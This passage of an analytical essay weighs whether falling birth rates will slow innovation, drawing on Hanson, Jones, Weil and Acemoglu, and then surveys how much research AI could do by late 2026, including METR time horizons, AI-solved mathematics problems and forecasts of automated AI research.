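T = D · log₂(1 + H/D)

Hanson uses a doubling time of 23.9 years, based on the world economy since 1980. If world fertility settles at 1.48, the population halves every two generations, or 60 years. Hanson lets the economy shrink at the same rate as the population. Then

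T = 23.9 × log₂(1 + 60/23.9) = 23.9 × 1.81 = 43 years

Hanson adds 30 years for the growth still to come before the population peaks, for a total of 73 years. The total is 58 years with a fertility rate of 1.05 and 92 years with a rate of 1.68. Hanson concludes that the world has less than about 60 to 90 years' worth of innovation left before a pause that could last for centuries. These are years of progress at the familiar rate, so the innovation would be spread over a much longer period.

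The 54 years in the worked example start when researcher numbers stop growing, so they should be compared with Hanson's 43, not with the 73. The two figures are close because Hanson's formula is Jones's ceiling in different notation, with β·g0 equal to ln 2/D and λη equal to ln 2/H, and the doubling times are almost the same. The worked example's β·g0 of 3% a year corresponds to a doubling time of 23.1 years. The figures differ mainly because research input declines faster in Hanson's case. His shrinks by about 1.2% a year at full weight, while a 1% annual fall in researchers with λ = 0.75 counts as only 0.75% a year, a halving time of 92 years. Putting 23.1 and 92 into Hanson's formula gives 54 years.

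The agreement between the two is therefore not independent confirmation. If the idea production function gives the wrong relationship between the number of people and discovery, Hanson's estimate is wrong too.

### Is innovation really proportional to the size of the economy?

In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson bases his argument for proportionality on past growth, which has been roughly exponential apart from a few rare jumps. People find the easiest innovations first, which should slow progress, but greater wealth and better tools make new ones easier to find, which should speed it up. Hanson infers from the growth record that these two effects have roughly cancelled out. He adds that better organisation is unlikely to make up for a smaller world, because firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation locally without much success.

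Several readers of Overcoming Bias disagreed. One argued that historically, innovation has mostly made population growth possible rather than the reverse, and that with good institutions, a tenth of the people could produce more innovation than today. The point about causation is serious, because if some of the historical link between population and innovation comes from innovation feeding more people, the link overstates how much a population decline would reduce innovation.

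Better institutions would help, but less than one might expect. In the worked example with a shrinking workforce, all future progress equals 54 years of progress at the old rate. If reforms immediately doubled every researcher's productivity, which would be an extraordinary achievement, that total would rise by only 19 years, to 73.

Another reader cited the Black Death, which the reader says killed half of Europe's people, and the Renaissance that followed. This is a weak test of the theory. The reader concedes that the Renaissance was not mainly a burst of technology, and a regional population loss that was later reversed is poor evidence about a worldwide decline that never ends. Evidence from recent decades, including work by Daron Acemoglu and co-authors summarised in the NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?*, is more relevant and links lower birth rates to faster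 productivity growth.

World output is also a crude measure of research effort. Hanson's formula does not account for rising research intensity, except in the guess that growth will continue for another 30 years.

Hanson writes that innovation "grinds to a halt" in a shrinking economy. Some readers accepted the model but found this description too alarming, and one replied that innovation slows but doesn't stop as long as there are people around. Both views are right in a sense, because growth in these models never quite reaches zero. Each generation is slightly richer than the last, but the gains shrink so quickly that their total is limited.

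Another reader estimated that 150 years of innovation remain, compared with Hanson's 73. This reader assumed that a constant population would keep innovating at a constant rate, then added up all future person-years. The estimate is slightly too high because it holds the population constant for 60 years and then halves it all at once. A smooth decline gives about 117 years. The remaining gap comes from β, which the reader set to zero, whereas Hanson assumed that the economy has to keep growing for progress to stay steady.

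One objection is that the slowdown may not matter if progress is measured against years of human life instead of calendar years. In Hanson's model, half as many people produce half as much innovation in a year, but they also live half as many person-years, so each invention arrives after the same number of person-years as in a larger population. Someone who didn't know when they would be born would have no reason to prefer faster progress. If λ is below 1, they should slightly prefer the smaller population, because its researchers duplicate less of each other's work. This is a reasonable way to view human history as a whole, but calendar time still matters to people alive now, such as patients waiting for a cure.

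Hanson treats the estimate as a deadline for building human-level AI, and therefore worries about policies that would slow AI down.

### The effect on living standards

David Weil, an economist at Brown University, is much less worried. In *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?* (2026), he compared age-adjusted consumption per person under different fertility rates, holding other factors constant. He used simulation models and population projections from the United Nations and the US Social Security Administration. The comparison covers the cost of supporting children and old people, the investment needed to equip new workers, government debt, natural resources and the speed of technological progress. Weil finds that continued low fertility would probably lower American living standards slightly, but only after a long adjustment. Raising fertility back to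 replacement would make people worse off for several decades.

The delay arises because a fall in births reduces the number of children immediately but the number of workers only about twenty years later. A forerunner of the article, *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely* (Weil, 2024), measures this with a support ratio, the number of working-age adults divided by the total needs of the population. One set of weights in that paper puts the needs of someone under 20 at 0.72 times those of a working-age adult, and the needs of someone over 65 at 1.27 times.

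In a population of 25 children, 55 workers and 20 retired people, the support ratio is 55/(0.72 × 25 + 55 + 1.27 × 20) = 0.559. If births fall and there are 20 children instead of 25, the ratio rises to 0.580, so everyone can consume almost 4% more. A generation later, there are five fewer workers, and the ratio is 50/(0.72 × 20 + 50 + 1.27 × 20) = 0.557, slightly below where it started. Raising the birth rate has the opposite effects, so the ratio falls first, because the extra children need support for decades before any of them work.

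Weil found both stages in South Korea. The working-age share of its population rose from 46% to 64% between 1975 and 2000, which added 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in income per person. Between 2020 and 2050 the support ratio is set to fall by 27.5%, or by 32.5% with the age weights. Much of this fall is the end of a temporary boom. To find the lasting effect, Weil used South Korean death rates to compare populations with stable age structures. If the population shrinks by 2% a year, roughly the result of a fertility rate of 1, consumption is 7.5% lower than with a constant population, or 14.5% lower with the age weights. A shrinking population also spends less than a growing one on equipping new workers, which offsets part of the loss.

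A 14.5% loss would wipe out about twelve years of growth at 1.25% a year. Slower discovery causes a far larger loss in the long run. In the worked example, a century of shrinking researcher numbers leaves technology 54% below the level it would have reached with steady growth.

Weil includes technological progress but still finds a small effect, and the 2024 paper gives several reasons. Countries share technology, so South Korea will have much the same technology in 2075 whether or not its own population shrinks. The spread of education will also keep adding researchers for decades. In one projection, the world's population starts to fall in 2075, but the number of people with a secondary education is still rising in 2100. Finally, educating more of the existing population is a far more efficient way for a government to get more scientists than raising the birth rate.

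The first reason is right for any single country. If the number of researchers in the United States, about a sixth of the world's total, fell by 1% a year while the number elsewhere stayed constant, the level of technology after 30 years would be only about 0.3% lower than otherwise. But most frontier countries have low fertility at the same time, so the effects add up.

Even if the number of researchers shrinks worldwide, technology falls only slowly behind the level it would reach with a constant number. After 30 years of 1% annual decline in researchers, technology is 2% lower, and after a century it is 10% lower. Because newborns take time to become researchers, a fall in births today would lower technology by perhaps 2% almost sixty years from now. Weil describes the effect as small and late, which is consistent with Jones's equation over that period.

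But this compares low fertility with replacement fertility, and in both cases the population eventually stops growing. It leaves out the larger part of the slowdown, which happens because researcher numbers stop growing and would occur with replacement fertility too. Weil has a strong case that higher birth rates would do little for living standards in this century, but that doesn't mean discovery will keep its present pace.

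## Have falling birth rates slowed innovation anywhere so far?

No country offers a clear case. Rich countries have had low fertility for decades, so if fewer births quickly reduced innovation, some decline should be visible by now. *Fertility in High-Income Countries* (Bloom, Kuhn and Prettner, 2023) reports that average fertility in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from 3.29 children per woman in 1960 to 1.63 in 2019, when only Israel was above replacement. The paper also notes that low fertility tends to go with faster economic growth. That correlation proves little by itself, because people usually have fewer children as they get richer.

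### Birth rates in 1950 and growth since 1970

*Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) tries to get round this problem by comparing birth rates in 1950 with economic growth between 1970 and 2020. The birth rate here is the number of births per 100 people, which is different from the fertility rate. Worldwide, it fell from 3.78 in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025.

People born in 1950 started work around 1970, so the 1950 birth rate affected the workforce from then on. Parents in 1950 could hardly have known how fast their country's economy would grow in the 1990s, so that growth is unlikely to have influenced how many children they had. Population growth would be a worse measure, because a booming economy raises it by attracting migrants and helping people live longer. The comparison also adjusts for each country's income in 1970 and its numbers of younger and older workers.

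Countries with a birth rate one point lower in 1950 had about 27% higher GDP per working-age adult in 2020. Their total GDP was about the same, so fewer workers were producing as much. The US birth rate in 1950 was 1.6 points below Mexico's, and by the paper's estimates that gap explains about three-quarters of the difference between the two countries' later growth rates.

The gain appears only once the smaller generation reaches working age. MIT's *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026), a summary from the research centre behind the paper, puts the gain at about 22% forty years after the births and 29% after sixty years.

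Acemoglu and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern across 722 US commuting zones, areas where most residents also work. A birth rate one point lower in 1940 was associated with about 15% more wage growth between 1960 and 2020, after adjusting for changes in workers' age, sex, race and education.

### Why scarce workers might raise productivity

Standard growth theory predicts part of this, because when there are fewer workers, each has more machines to work with and produces more. But the theory also predicts that total output will fall and that firms will eventually invest less. Acemoglu and colleagues found no fall in total output, and the capital stock seems to have risen across countries. Neither women's employment nor a faster move out of farming explained the gain in output per worker, and better education explained little of it.

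They argue that scarce young workers make labour-saving technology more profitable, so firms develop and install more of it. In their model, a 1% rise in the number of young workers changes GDP by

w · (1 − m/d) percent

- w is the share of GDP that goes to young workers.
- m is how strongly automation reduces the value of an extra young worker.
- d is how quickly the benefits of further automation diminish.

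If technology didn't respond, losing 1% of young workers would reduce GDP by w%. If m is greater than d, technology responds so strongly that GDP rises. The model also allows a shortage of workers to discourage firms from developing new technology, if that technology makes workers more valuable instead of replacing them.

Fifty years after a one-point drop in the birth rate, the working-age population is about 16% smaller. Labour receives roughly 60% of GDP, so the direct loss of GDP should be about 0.6 × 16% = 9.6%. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that total factor productivity, the usual measure of technology, is about 15% higher by then, more than enough to make up the loss. For individual US industries, though, they couldn't distinguish the productivity gain from zero.

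Earlier research supports the mechanism more directly. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that places with ageing workforces adopted robots faster, especially in industries that relied on young and middle-aged workers. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018) found that American farms mechanised when immigration restrictions cut off their supply of Mexican workers.

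#### Soldiers and civilians

A low birth rate makes a population smaller and older. To separate the effects of size and age, Acemoglu and colleagues looked at deaths in the Second World War across 31 countries. Civilian deaths reduced the population at all ages, while military deaths were mostly among young men.

Military losses equal to 1% of the population were associated with about 9% higher GDP per person in 1985. Civilian losses of the same size were associated with about 4% lower GDP per person, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. The paper attributes the gains to a shortage of young workers, not to a smaller population. It also cites a study by Bergeaud and colleagues (2025), who found that French regions with more military deaths in the First World War later produced more labour-saving patents.

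The Second World War comparison is at most weak evidence. It adjusts only for income in 1935, and the countries differed in many other ways after the war. For example, Poland lost an enormous number of civilians and then spent four decades under communism. Most of West Germany's dead were soldiers, and after the war it had a market economy and American aid.

#### Is this innovation?

Much of the response is probably adoption of existing technology rather than the creation of new ideas, which is what the idea production function describes. A factory that installs an existing robot raises its country's productivity without adding to the world's stock of ideas. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves expect firms to respond mainly by adopting technology.

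Their patent data come closer to measuring invention. They counted patents from labour-intensive industries, patents in information and communication technology, and patents for automation. Across countries, a one-point lower birth rate went with a share of information and communication technology patents about 10 percentage points higher twenty years after the smaller generation started work. The other two shares also rose, but not by enough to rule out chance. Because these are all shares of a country's patents, they show inventors turning towards labour-saving technology, but not whether the total amount of invention rose or fell.

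### How strong is the evidence?

The economics blogger Noah Smith finds the mechanism plausible but doubts the results, partly because the estimates shrink as the authors adjust for more differences between countries. The table shows the gain in income per worker from a one-point lower birth rate, with 95% margins of error. The basic version adjusts for starting income and the numbers of younger and older workers. The full version adds education, urbanisation and region, plus local shares of manufacturing and farming for commuting zones.

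| Comparison | Basic version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Countries, 1970–2020 | 23% ± 22 | 4% ± 24 |
| Countries, two 25-year periods | 22% ± 10 | 11% ± 12 |
| Commuting zones, 1960–2020 | 15% ± 8 | 7% ± 4 |
| Commuting zones, two 30-year periods | 11% ± 4 | 8% ± 2 |

The 50-year result for countries almost disappears in the full version, which includes controls for education and region. If these controls explain that much, unmeasured differences between countries might explain the rest. Smith points out that the controls don't include institutions, although Acemoglu won a Nobel prize for work on how institutions make countries rich or poor.

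Smith also objects to the claim that low birth rates don't reduce total GDP, because failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none. The 50-year comparison supports this objection, since the effect of a one-point lower birth rate on total GDP could be anything from a loss of about 25% to a gain of about 26%. The 9.6% loss expected if technology didn't respond at all is well within that range. The comparison over two 25-year periods is more precise and gives the claim some support, since it suggests that total GDP rose.

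The commuting-zone results are statistically stronger, but American cities aren't separate economies. Smith notes that places like Boston, New York and San Francisco had low birth rates in 1940 and fast wage growth later. After 1970, talented people and high-tech firms gathered in such cities, which would have raised wages there regardless of the birth rate. Adjusting for education doesn't fully correct for this, because two people with the same degree can differ greatly in skill.

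### Studies that find ageing harmful

*The Effect of Population Aging on Economic Growth* (Maestas, Mullen and Powell, 2023) compared US states between 1980 and 2010 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The study used only the part of each state's ageing that could be predicted from the ages of the people already living there. A 10% increase in the share of people aged 60 or over lowered GDP per person by 5.5%. Two-thirds of the loss came from slower growth in output per worker, which labour scarcity is supposed to raise. Ageing took about 0.3 percentage points a year off US growth.

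When Acemoglu and colleagues reran this analysis without the controls for each state's mix of industries, the 5.5% loss shrank to 0.3%. When they kept those controls but left out Alaska, Hawaii and Washington DC, the loss was 3.5% and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

The second result is a real problem for Maestas and colleagues, since a finding about the United States shouldn't depend on three small places. The first is less damaging. A state's growth depends heavily on its industries, so there is a good case for controlling for them. The same controls also reduce the commuting-zone result in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* from 11% to 7%, and to about 3% in the full version.

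Fumio Hayashi (2025) studied 52 countries that had low fertility and high life expectancy by 1990. In the version of the analysis that Acemoglu and colleagues reproduced, income grew about 0.35 percentage points a year more slowly between 1990 and 2020 where the ratio of older to younger adults was 10% higher. They object that Hayashi compares income growth with the level of ageing. When they compared it with the change in ageing, the negative relationship disappeared.

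But Hayashi had a reason for using the level of ageing. Hayashi argues that younger workers do much of the research, so their number affects how fast productivity grows, as in the idea production function. Comparing growth with the change in ageing tests a different theory. Hayashi's approach has its own weakness, because countries also use research done elsewhere.

Research, including *Demographics and Entrepreneurship* by Liang, Wang and Lazear (2018), also links older populations to fewer new businesses. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that ageing may do this kind of damage but argue that something else has outweighed it.

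On balance, the evidence is good enough to reject the idea that a falling birth rate soon ruins a country's productivity, but not to show that low birth rates raise productivity. The true effect on a single country could easily be close to zero.

### Why comparing countries can't answer the global question

Even a perfect comparison of countries would provide little evidence about the effects of having fewer researchers worldwide, because ideas cross borders. Suppose a country with a low birth rate grows by 2.5% a year and a country with a high one grows by 2%. If a worldwide shortage of researchers then slows technology everywhere and cuts both growth rates by half a percentage point, the countries grow by 2% and 1.5%, and the gap between them stays the same.

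Acemoglu and colleagues estimate the effect of birth rates from gaps like this one. Their method includes a separate term for each period, which captures anything that affects all countries equally. This suits their question because it keeps an oil shock or a global boom from distorting the result. But the same term would also capture a slowdown in the world's supply of ideas, so their estimates would be the same whether or not one had happened.

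They say their results contradict models in which larger populations drive growth. That is fair for models in which each country relies on only its own ideas, but not for the model Jones uses, in which countries share ideas.

Most countries also contribute few of the ideas they use. *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026) collects records of innovations throughout history and finds them far more concentrated than population or output. For much of history, a single continent or a few countries produced more than half of the innovations. The main country results in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* give Madagascar as much weight as the United States. They therefore mostly reflect how well countries use technology, and are much weaker evidence of how fast the world invents it.

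History doesn't provide a global test either. The world's population roughly tripled between 1950 and 2020, and the number of researchers grew too. According to the NBER, the coming decline will be the first sustained one since the bubonic plague of the fourteenth century, long before organised research existed. World fertility below replacement would also be new, as it never happened even in wars or pandemics, according to Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026).

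A smaller world population would also mean fewer customers. Smith cites a 2004 paper by Acemoglu and Joshua Linn, who found that drug companies develop more new medicines when the market for them is larger. Firms that are short of workers may invent robots, but having fewer buyers discourages them from inventing other things. A single country can make up for missing customers by exporting, but this isn't possible for the world as a whole.

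Today's birth rates are also far lower than those in the historical data. Fernández-Villaverde, whom Smith quotes, calculates that a fertility rate of 1.56 leaves about 40% of the population after a century, while a rate of 0.75 leaves about 3.5%. South Korea now has 0.46 births per 100 people, so its birth rate can't fall by another full birth per 100. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that changes this fast are outside the range of their evidence.

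### What this means for timing

The lack of visible damage so far is no reason to change the expected start of a global slowdown (the 2030s) or the likely peak in researcher numbers (the 2050s or 2060s). The number of researchers was still growing throughout the period these studies cover, so the theory didn't predict that falling births would have reduced it yet.

Any push towards automation should come before that peak. Annual births worldwide peaked around 2012, so the number of people turning 20 will peak around 2032. In the historical data, income per worker starts to rise within about a decade of a smaller generation reaching working age. Firms in much of the world would therefore have a growing reason to automate from the 2030s onwards, and firms in China and other countries where births fell earlier already have one.

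In the earlier worked example, 30 years with a constant number of researchers leaves technology about 10% below the level it would have reached with steady growth. The estimated 15% productivity gain from a one-point lower birth rate would more than offset this loss if it applied worldwide. But the world's birth rate would have to fall from 1.71 to 0.71, close to China's present 0.63, and much of the historical gain probably came from adopting existing technology. Poorer countries can keep catching up this way for decades, so average incomes could keep rising well after discovery has slowed. Countries already at the frontier have much less to copy and would be affected by the slowdown sooner.

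## How much research can AI do now, and when is it expected to do most of it?

By December 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but it was little better than chance at telling good research proposals from bad ones. It does best at work that a computer can check, and finds work that calls for judgement harder. In a laboratory, both people and machines have to wait for the experiment to finish before they can get a result.

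### Work that a computer can check

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates the difficulty of a task by how long skilled people need to complete it. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days, for publicly available models. The tasks are mostly in software, and a computer can check the answers.

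They found that time horizons now double about every 110 days, which is faster than before. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. If the current trend continues, the time horizon will reach a working month (about 170 hours) in September 2027 and a working year (about 2,000 hours) in October 2028.

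Measurement errors affect these dates less than one might expect. METR has to estimate how long people take to do its test tasks, and no human tester succeeded at some of the hardest ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors of this kind could make the time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short but would change the doubling time by less than 10%. An error of 2.3 times would move the dates by only about four months. The dates depend much more on whether a model that can do a year-long test task can also do a year of real research.

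Mathematics provides evidence that doesn't depend on estimates of task length. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. Levent Alpöge, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, resolved perhaps the most famous problem, the Riemann hypothesis, on 20 November, working with the company's internal Claude models.

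A computer can sometimes find a counterexample by searching, without much insight, but counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 major open problems and in October published results on 372 of them. About 63% of these results were full solutions, so the model completely solved around 6% of the problems it tried. Human mathematicians had failed to solve any of them.

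Leech and colleagues estimate that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost about 17 times that, or $1,700 to $17,000. That is at most a couple of months of a mathematician's salary.

Few of these results will raise living standards soon. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of them, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he expects some of the ideas behind them to prove useful once people or AI models understand them. Mathematicians are also a tiny share of the world's roughly 11 million researchers.

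### Choosing experiments and judging ideas

Much of a researcher's skill is deciding what to try, and two tests of this from 2026 gave very different results. In *TasteVal*, published in October, Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each problem. Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so they probably matched the best experts around mid-2026.

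In *TASTE*, from August, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with expert judges on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the authors estimated people would score 77%. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near 50%, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, scored below 50%.

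Wang's results cover only 92 pairs, so luck can move a score by about ten percentage points in either direction. The results therefore don't show that models have become worse judges, but they also show nothing like the rapid improvement in TasteVal.

The most likely reason for the difference is that TasteVal gives models feedback. A model that chooses a bad experiment there soon gets a bad result and can try something else. In TASTE, it has to predict whether a project is worthwhile before anyone has done it, as a funder or a PhD supervisor does. Companies also find it harder to train models for this kind of prediction, because they improve models largely by rewarding successful attempts, which works best when a computer can grade thousands of attempts quickly.

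METR's own tests of judgement had similar results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are getting better at tasks that are hard to score.

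OpenAI has measured how well agents do its researchers' everyday work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks involving *inference* (running a model after its training is finished). By METR's definition, OpenAI's figures imply a time horizon of roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's figure of 27 hours. Work inside a company is messier than a test, and much of it depends on code and decisions that nobody has explained to the agent.

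### Science at a desk

Sergey Gusev and David Bernal Neira of Purdue University describe an experiment in their own fields in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). They gave groups of AI agents a topic, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to make useful progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, including thermodynamics and catalysis.

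The two researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but estimated that checking everything would take months. They concluded that agents can already do a large part of routine theoretical research, at least in fields like theirs. That seems plausible, but nobody will know how much of the work is both correct and new until someone reviews the rest.

Checking AI's work has become the bottleneck for other scientists too. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, in which 46% of those who saved time by using AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

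*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of how AI has affected scientists' output. In the largest study, which covered 41.3 million papers, researchers who used AI published three times as many papers as others and received almost five times as many citations, but the range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5%. Across the studies, evidence that AI leads to more original work or more breakthroughs is ambiguous or negative.

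These studies provide little evidence of what AI can do now, because most of the papers they cover were written before the agents of 2026 existed. The comparison between users and non-users is also unfair, since the most productive scientists may be the most eager to try new tools. But the studies are a good reason not to measure AI's contribution by counting papers.

### Science in a laboratory

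AI has made less difference to experimental science, and the best evidence that it helps comes from experiments unusually well suited to it. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a largely automated laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients and cut the cost of making one protein by 40%.

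The model had a single number to improve, robots could run thousands of tests at once, and each round gave quick results. Few experiments have these advantages. People still had to prepare and load the materials. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents proposed laboratory experiments in a sixth field, but nobody has tested those proposals.

Physical work limits the pace of medical research even when AI does the thinking. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for a lung disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and to design a drug called rentosertib that acts on it. The company had a candidate drug within about 18 months, but testing in people took much longer. In 2025, Insilico and its collaborators published the results of a trial in 71 patients, who took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Larger trials have to follow before the drug can reach the market, and a more capable model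 can't shorten the time it takes to give patients a 12-week treatment.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI companies should be the first to benefit from research automation. Their research consists mostly of writing code and running experiments on computers, and they can use their best models before anyone else.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough study of the question, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes it in detail. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as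 3. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

#### How much help a doubling implies

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) works out how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

AI models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because better algorithms get more out of that power. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, so faster improvement in algorithms must have. If algorithms supplied between half and two-thirds of progress before, they must now be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace of progress to have doubled.

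Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

rate of improvement ∝ √(research work × experimental compute)

With the same amount of compute, improving algorithms three times as fast takes nine times as much research work. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times as much work. Faster progress also uses up the easiest improvements sooner, so the amount of work has to keep rising. Cotra's best guess for the present is about ten times as much work, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

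The result depends heavily on the starting figure. When METR included models from all developers, it found progress only 1.4 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that speedup, it made progress about 1.3 times as fast. The same calculation then gives only 2 to 2.5 times as much research work, before accounting for easy improvements running out.

#### Reasons for doubt

Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the main points. Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

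Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but it cautions that these mostly cover programming and mathematics. Progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks that are harder to check.

Google DeepMind's experience seems to contradict Anthropic's. In October 2026, the company saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Capability had risen at a steady rate on the company's internal measure. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

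Yet Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International reported this in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

Both statements can be true. If ideas get harder to find, even a steady pace of progress takes ever more research, and AI could be doing much of the added work without speeding up progress. But AI's help would then be much smaller at Google DeepMind than METR's estimate implies for Anthropic. The October statement is better evidence about speed because it rests on measurements, while the interview gives one executive's view of what mattered.

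OpenAI's figures measure activity more than progress. In September, the company reported that AI agents did three days' work for every day its researchers worked, according to Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). OpenAI warned in *Research acceleration* (2026) that overall progress probably wouldn't increase as fast as such measures. People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model.

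AI is very probably speeding up AI research at the leading companies, though the amount varies by company. Applying METR's 80% share to its two main estimates gives a speed-up of about 1.3 to 1.7 times. Some well-informed people expected less. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

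### When will AI do most AI research?

The shortest detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. It forecasts two milestones:

- An *Automated Coder* is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* is an AI so capable that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

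Both milestones fall short of full automation. A company could prefer AI researchers to human ones and still do better with both, for example if people are better at choosing projects.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) reports that every forecaster in the group expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI down much.

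The group's forecasts have moved later, then earlier. *AI 2027* described AI taking over all coding and then becoming superintelligent during 2027. By the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, had a median forecast of late 2029 for an Automated Coder alone. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought this forward to mid-2028, partly because time horizons were growing faster than expected. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The move to 2027 came after METR's study of Anthropic.

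The group makes these forecasts in several ways. It first extrapolated time horizons, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. They assume that the speed-up minus one doubles at regular intervals, so a speed-up of 1.5 times becomes 2, then 3, then 5.

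Others reach similar dates. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. It met its previous goal, an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, by the September 2026 deadline. That makes the 2028 goal more credible, though a company's goal isn't a median forecast.

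Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also now expects AI companies to automate their research sooner. However, Davidson does not take this to mean that progress will then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold it back.

#### What the sceptics' evidence implies

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a good case that these forecasts are too early. Naam compared extrapolations of METR's results with records of how AI performs inside companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizon was 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's, and the gap was growing.

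We can estimate the delay this implies by starting from OpenAI's internal time horizon of about three hours instead of METR's 27, and by considering what happens if the horizon doubles half as fast.

| Starting point and doubling time | Horizon of a working month | Horizon of a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| 3 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | August 2028 | September 2029 |
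| 3 hours, doubling every 7.2 months | May 2030 | mid-2032 |

Naam's objection therefore moves the dates by one to four years. That matters a great deal to anyone preparing for automated AI research, but it barely affects the comparison with population decline. Progress would have to slow far more, or stop, to delay these milestones until the 2050s.

### When will AI do most other research?

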